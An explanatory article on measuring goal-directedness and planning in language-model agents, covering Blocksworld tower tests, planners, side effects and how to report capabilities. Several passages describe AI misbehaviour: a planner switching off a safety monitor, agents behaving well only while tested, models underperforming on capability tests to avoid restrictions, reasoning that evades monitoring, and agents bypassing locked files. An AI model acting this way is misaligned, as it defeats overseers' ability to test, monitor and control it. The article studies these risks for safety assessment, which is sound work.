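The tasks use a version of Blocksworld in which blocks are 5 to 10 centimetres tall and the model can measure them. Each reading has a random error, with a standard deviation of 10% of the true height, but the model may take as many readings as it likes. There are four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

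| Task | What the model must do | Parts tested alone |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, as equal as possible | Listing divisions, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose the division and build the towers | The same three, and building given towers |
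| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All five |

In the last two tasks, the environment replaces one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserts a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

Averaging repeated readings reduces ordering errors. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 centimetres tall, comparing one reading of each puts them in the wrong order about a third of the time, while comparing averages of nine readings of each does so about a tenth of the time.

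### What the tower tests found

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, which is a score of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. On the two tasks that required measuring, their scores were close enough to 1 that the test couldn't rule out full use of their abilities.

The models fell short mainly in measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was only the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 9.65, 5.26, 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 centimetres. It wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but it continued without doing so and built suboptimal towers.

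A perfect solver would not have made this run succeed, because the readings were too inaccurate to show which arrangement was best. Given those readings, it would put the last two blocks in one tower, which makes the shorter tower 21.61 centimetres. Pairing the third block with the fifth gives 21.49, only 0.12 less, and single readings are often wrong by half a centimetre or more.

Greater success also did not always mean greater goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building given towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose which towers to build, so their goal-directedness was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes in that task too, but about as many as their separate abilities predicted. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait, although the evidence comes from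 only eight models in one toy world.

Everitt and colleagues found that long conversations were not the main cause of the shortfall. When they led the Gemini models through the parts one after another in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the undivided task. Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the prompt told it to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below its ceiling.

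The results leave out reasoning models, which is their most important limit. Everitt and colleagues tried some, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Reasoning models later rivalled competition planners, so the results describe an earlier generation of models. None of the models tested had planning tools. The test also assesses only pursuit of the stated goal, and a model trained to give short answers may have stopped measuring to keep its answer short.

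The formula also assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the separate parts. Suppose random play scores 10 and a model could reach 14, but it underperforms on both the parts and the full task, so that its estimated ceiling and actual result are both 12. The formula then gives a perfect score of 1, although the model achieved only half of its possible improvement over random play.

### How a planner changes the score

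A planner counts as an available resource, so it raises the ceiling. Take an agent whose random, full-use and actual scores are 10, 14 and 13, and suppose a planner lifts the ceiling to 18 and the agent's result to 15:

| Agent | Random play | Ceiling | Actual result | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a planner | 10 | 14 | 13 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| With a planner | 10 | 18 | 15 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

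The agent achieves more with the planner, but its measured goal-directedness falls because the ceiling rose by 4 and the result by only 2. To keep its old score, the agent's result would have to rise by 3, three quarters of the rise in the ceiling, to reach 16. If it reached 17, its goal-directedness would rise to 0.88.

An assessor can also get a meaningless number by mixing the two rows. Dividing the result with a planner by the ceiling without one gives 5/4, or 1.25. The opposite mistake gives 3/8, or 0.38, which makes the agent look far less diligent than it is.

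Whether a planning tool raises or lowers the score depends on where the agent falls short. Five blocks form two towers in only 15 ways, so a short program could compare them all and make the planning parts of the tower tasks perfect. This would raise the ceiling, but an agent that still measured each block only once would improve little, and its score would probably fall. If the agent's main problem was losing track of its plan halfway, a program that stored the plan and supplied the next action could bring its results close to the new ceiling and raise its score.

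The result and the ceiling matter more for judging risk than the ratio between them. The result of 15 describes what the agent does now. The ceiling of 18 is an estimate of what it could do if a better prompt or more training got it to use its tools fully, and developers have good commercial reasons to provide both. A report that gave only the fall in the ratio from 0.75 to 0.63 would not show that the result and the ceiling had both risen.

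### Later measurements

No one appears to have published a repeat of the tower tests with current reasoning models and planning tools. The closest later work is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, on grids where it had to move around walls to a goal square. The model could see the whole grid. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids.

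A model may make a wrong move because it represents the map incorrectly. The researchers used probes to reconstruct the model's map from its hidden states, and found that on average 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. If the model made those moves because its map was wrong, it was still pursuing the goal, and judging it by behaviour alone underestimates how goal-directed it is. However, some errors in the reconstructed map may come from the probe rather than the model, and with only four possible moves, some wrong moves will fit the reconstructed map by chance.

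The same model also sometimes picked up objects that were irrelevant to its goal. When the grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. A classical planner has no such bias, because a key affects its choice of actions only if the goal or some precondition refers to one.

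Agents doing ordinary computer work behave similarly to the models that measured too little. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on long, repetitive jobs, such as entering data from many receipts. The agents often declared a job finished before they had dealt with every item. One using GPT-5.4 completed about 16% of the easier jobs and 7% of the harder ones. But without an estimate of the best the agent could do, nobody can tell how much of the failure was due to lack of ability.

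Persistence isn't always good. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes coding agents that give up too early from those that keep using up their budget, or try unsafe workarounds, when they should ask for help. If the score counts only finished tasks, an agent that bypasses a locked file will look more goal-directed than one that reports the lock to its user.

### Weak planning as a reason for lower concern

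A system that can't carry out long plans can't carry out long harmful ones. The closest published version of this argument appears to be in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review for policymakers published in February 2026. One chapter covers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

The chapter gives three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must have the necessary capabilities, they must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. Planning is one of these capabilities, along with deception, evading oversight and several others. According to the report, agents at the time could not operate on their own for long enough to cause loss of control. They failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt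 to obstacles. The report concluded that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

Its figures quickly became outdated. The best agents then succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, and the length of task that agents could manage had been doubling about every seven months. By November, METR's figures were 27 hours for task length and about 3.6 months for doubling time. The evidence from February can therefore no longer rule out that current agents could escape control, though the newer figures don't establish that they could.

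A second weakness of the argument is that anyone can download a planner. Whether this matters depends on why the agent failed. A planner and an execution monitor can keep an exact record of what the agent has done and what remains, but they are much less useful against surprises. In the report, a pop-up advertisement disrupted one agent. A planner can't deal with a pop-up until someone adds it to the formal description, along with an action for closing it.

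Loss of control is also very different from a classical planning problem. People would react to what the system did, much of the relevant information would be hidden, and nobody would supply a list of possible actions with their effects. Giving a weak chatbot the planner Fast Downward would not make it dangerous in this way. There is much less reason for reassurance about harmful tasks that somebody can describe formally, such as choosing the order of steps in an attack on a computer network whose layout is known. For these tasks, a model's poor score on planning tests is weak evidence of what it could do with a planner.

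### Long-term planning as a danger in itself

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) regard long-term planning as a distinct source of danger. They argue that agents trained by reinforcement learning, and long-term planning agents in general, have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control.

An incentive to switch off a monitor can arise in an ordinary planning task, without any hostility. Suppose a delivery robot has a monitor that stops it from entering a closed area, and the PDDL file includes an action for switching the monitor off. If the only route to the goal leads through the closed area, every valid plan switches the monitor off first. That makes "monitor off" a landmark (a condition every valid plan must meet at some point), and the planner treats it like any other precondition.

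Cohen and colleagues add that tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in sufficiently capable agents. If an agent can recognise a test, behaving well until the test is over may be part of its best plan. The International AI Safety Report describes some early evidence of this from experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

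The existence of planners that use little compute suggests that the length of a plan is a poor sign of danger. Fast Downward can produce plans of more than a thousand actions, but it has no way to deceive anyone, because it works only with what its input file defines. The robot's planner could switch off the monitor only because someone had written the monitor and the switch into the domain. Nobody has to do this for a large language model, since it was trained on a great deal of text about people, their rules and how they supervise machines.

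The proposed controls also have a gap, because a company could connect a permitted model to a free planner and obtain a system that plans further ahead than the model alone, without any new training. Rules based only on the resources used in training would not account for this added ability. They would still cover the most expensive component, the large model that supplies the knowledge of the world, but a regulator would have to assess the combined system to know how far ahead it can plan.

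### Goals that leave something out

A planner achieves exactly the goal in its file, which is dangerous when the goal is incomplete. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change a plan makes that the goal does not specify. By this definition, the six-action plan for the three blocks has seven side effects, including that C ends up on the table and B is no longer clear. All seven are harmless and unavoidable, so a useful method has to distinguish harmful side effects from harmless ones.

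Klassen and colleagues ask whether a plan prevents others from reaching their goals. In their example, a robot truck has to drive to a factory but leaks oil, and animals can't cross the oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it cuts the animals off from all three. The truck can also clean as many as three squares, and a more careful plan that includes cleaning cuts off only the wood. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will never choose this one, because cleaning takes extra actions and brings the truck no closer to the factory.

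Klassen and colleagues give a weight to each goal that others might have, and score a plan by adding up the weights of the goals it makes unreachable. With equal weights of 1, the direct plan scores 3 and the careful plan scores 1. The weights can also be probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next animal will want to reach the tree, a 30% chance that it will want the fountain and a 20% chance that it will want the wood. The direct plan is certain to frustrate that animal, while the careful plan has a 20% chance of doing so. Klassen and colleagues convert the problem into one with action costs, which existing planners can solve.

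This works only because the researchers wrote the oil and the animals into the domain. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) point out in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that the same people used to write both the domain and the goal, so the goal usually covered everything in the domain that mattered. That is less likely when a program learns the domain from data and someone else states the goal. That person may not know which facts the domain contains, or may expect the planner to apply common sense. If the domain has no fact recording whether a vase is broken, the planner can't deliberately avoid breaking it.

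Klassen, McIlraith and Muise also foresaw that programs might turn requests in ordinary language into planning goals, which would encourage users to expect human-like understanding. Language models now do this. They can often state the unstated rule, but it may be missing from what the planner receives, as happened with the stacked rings. Using a planner can therefore remove common sense that the model would have applied on its own.

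People can add some of it back as explicit prohibitions. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) presents planners that accept a condition which must stay false throughout the plan, such as "the monitor is off". They also learn during the search which states lead inevitably to the forbidden condition, so they can stop exploring those states sooner. With this condition, the delivery robot's planner would report that no plan exists, and a person could decide what to do. But someone still has to think of each prohibition in advance.

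### Checking a plan before anything happens

A planner also has an advantage for safety, because it produces its whole plan before the agent takes the first action. A language model's plan is much harder to find out in advance. Probes of GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states could rarely predict more than its first few moves. A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but the International AI Safety Report warns that training against bad behaviour can lead models to produce text that evades monitoring.

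If a plan is explicit, a simple program can go through every state it would produce. The program can reject the plan if a forbidden fact becomes true, mark the actions nobody can undo, and list every change that isn't part of the goal. For the truck, this list would include each square the plan leaves covered in oil. A person would then only have to read the list, which is much easier than checking a thousand actions one by one.

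Such a check has several weaknesses:

- It covers only the facts in the file. If the domain doesn't mention oil, the direct route looks perfectly clean.
- The names in the file may mislead the reader. An action called "tidy-folder" may delete the only copy of a document, and a reviewer who sees only the name will approve it. The danger is greater if the agent wrote the file itself.
- The agent may not follow the plan. The approval means little unless a separate program controls the agent's access and allows only the approved actions.
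- Plans change. An agent that replans after every surprise needs a new check each time, and under time pressure people may stop reading.

Two suggestions by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise would help with the first weakness. One, based on earlier research, is for the planner to offer several different plans and let the user choose. A user who knows that the truck leaks can avoid a route past the beaver's tree, even if the file contains nothing about oil. Choosing takes time that people don't always have. The other suggestion is to extend execution monitoring to cover side effects as well as threats to the goal.

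Whether a planner makes an agent safer therefore depends on how people connect the two. If the agent writes the file, calls the planner and carries out the result on its own, the planner makes it more capable without giving anyone more insight. The same planner makes the agent easier to supervise if a person has checked the file and a separate program enforces the plan.

### What a capability assessment should report

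The International AI Safety Report distinguishes a *model*, such as GPT-5, from a *system*, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with other software. Planning scores need the same distinction. An assessor should run the same tasks with the model alone and with planning tools, and should record who wrote the formal description. Suppose the results for 100 tasks are as follows:

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
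|---|---|
| Model alone | 40 |
| Model with a planner, PDDL written by the model | 55 |
| Model with a planner, PDDL written by an expert | 85 |

The first row is useful for comparing models. The second is the best guide to what the agent could do without supervision, because nobody would be there to write the file for it. The third shows what a skilled person could achieve with the agent, which matters for deliberate misuse. Publishing only the 40 would understate that risk, and publishing only the 85 would overstate what the agent can do on its own. If models became better at writing PDDL, the agent could gain up to 30 tasks, the difference between the second and third rows.

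The expert's file needs checking too. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar note in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that every model of a complex setting leaves something out, whether a person or a machine produced it. The assessor should publish the file and test the resulting plans in an environment that follows the real rules, since VAL can only check a plan against the file.

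The report should also state the budget, including the number of attempts, tokens, running time and cost. The planners in the competition tests had 30 minutes per task, and the small Claude model in the step-by-step tests had three minutes, so their scores can't be compared directly. Reporting results at several budgets is better than reporting one, because it shows whether the agent was still improving when its budget ran out. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which tests agents on exploiting software flaws, found that gains shrank as runs grew longer.

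An assessor who measures goal-directedness should report the random score, the ceiling and the actual result separately, with the same tools available for all three. It also matters whether the agent called the planner on its own or because the prompt told it to. In the satellite tests, two of the agents often did not use the official checker. An agent that ignores a planner in a test may use it after a small change to its instructions, so the assessor should assume that it does when estimating the ceiling.

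A report of a failed test needs the same details as a report of a successful one. The International AI Safety Report notes that results depend heavily on the examples and prompts, which makes it hard to prove that a system can't do something dangerous. An agent may have failed without a planner, with a planner and a faulty file, or with every aid the assessor could think of, and only the last is strong evidence of a limit on what it can do.

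Ordinary planning benchmarks can't show how an agent treats things its goal doesn't mention. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point out that competition tasks assume the goal is complete, and they call for planning benchmarks designed to test safety. An assessor could place a valuable object on the shortest route, leave it out of the instructions, and count how often the agent destroys it with and without a planner. If the agent destroys it more often with the planner, the file it wrote for the planner probably omitted a constraint that the agent follows when it plans alone.
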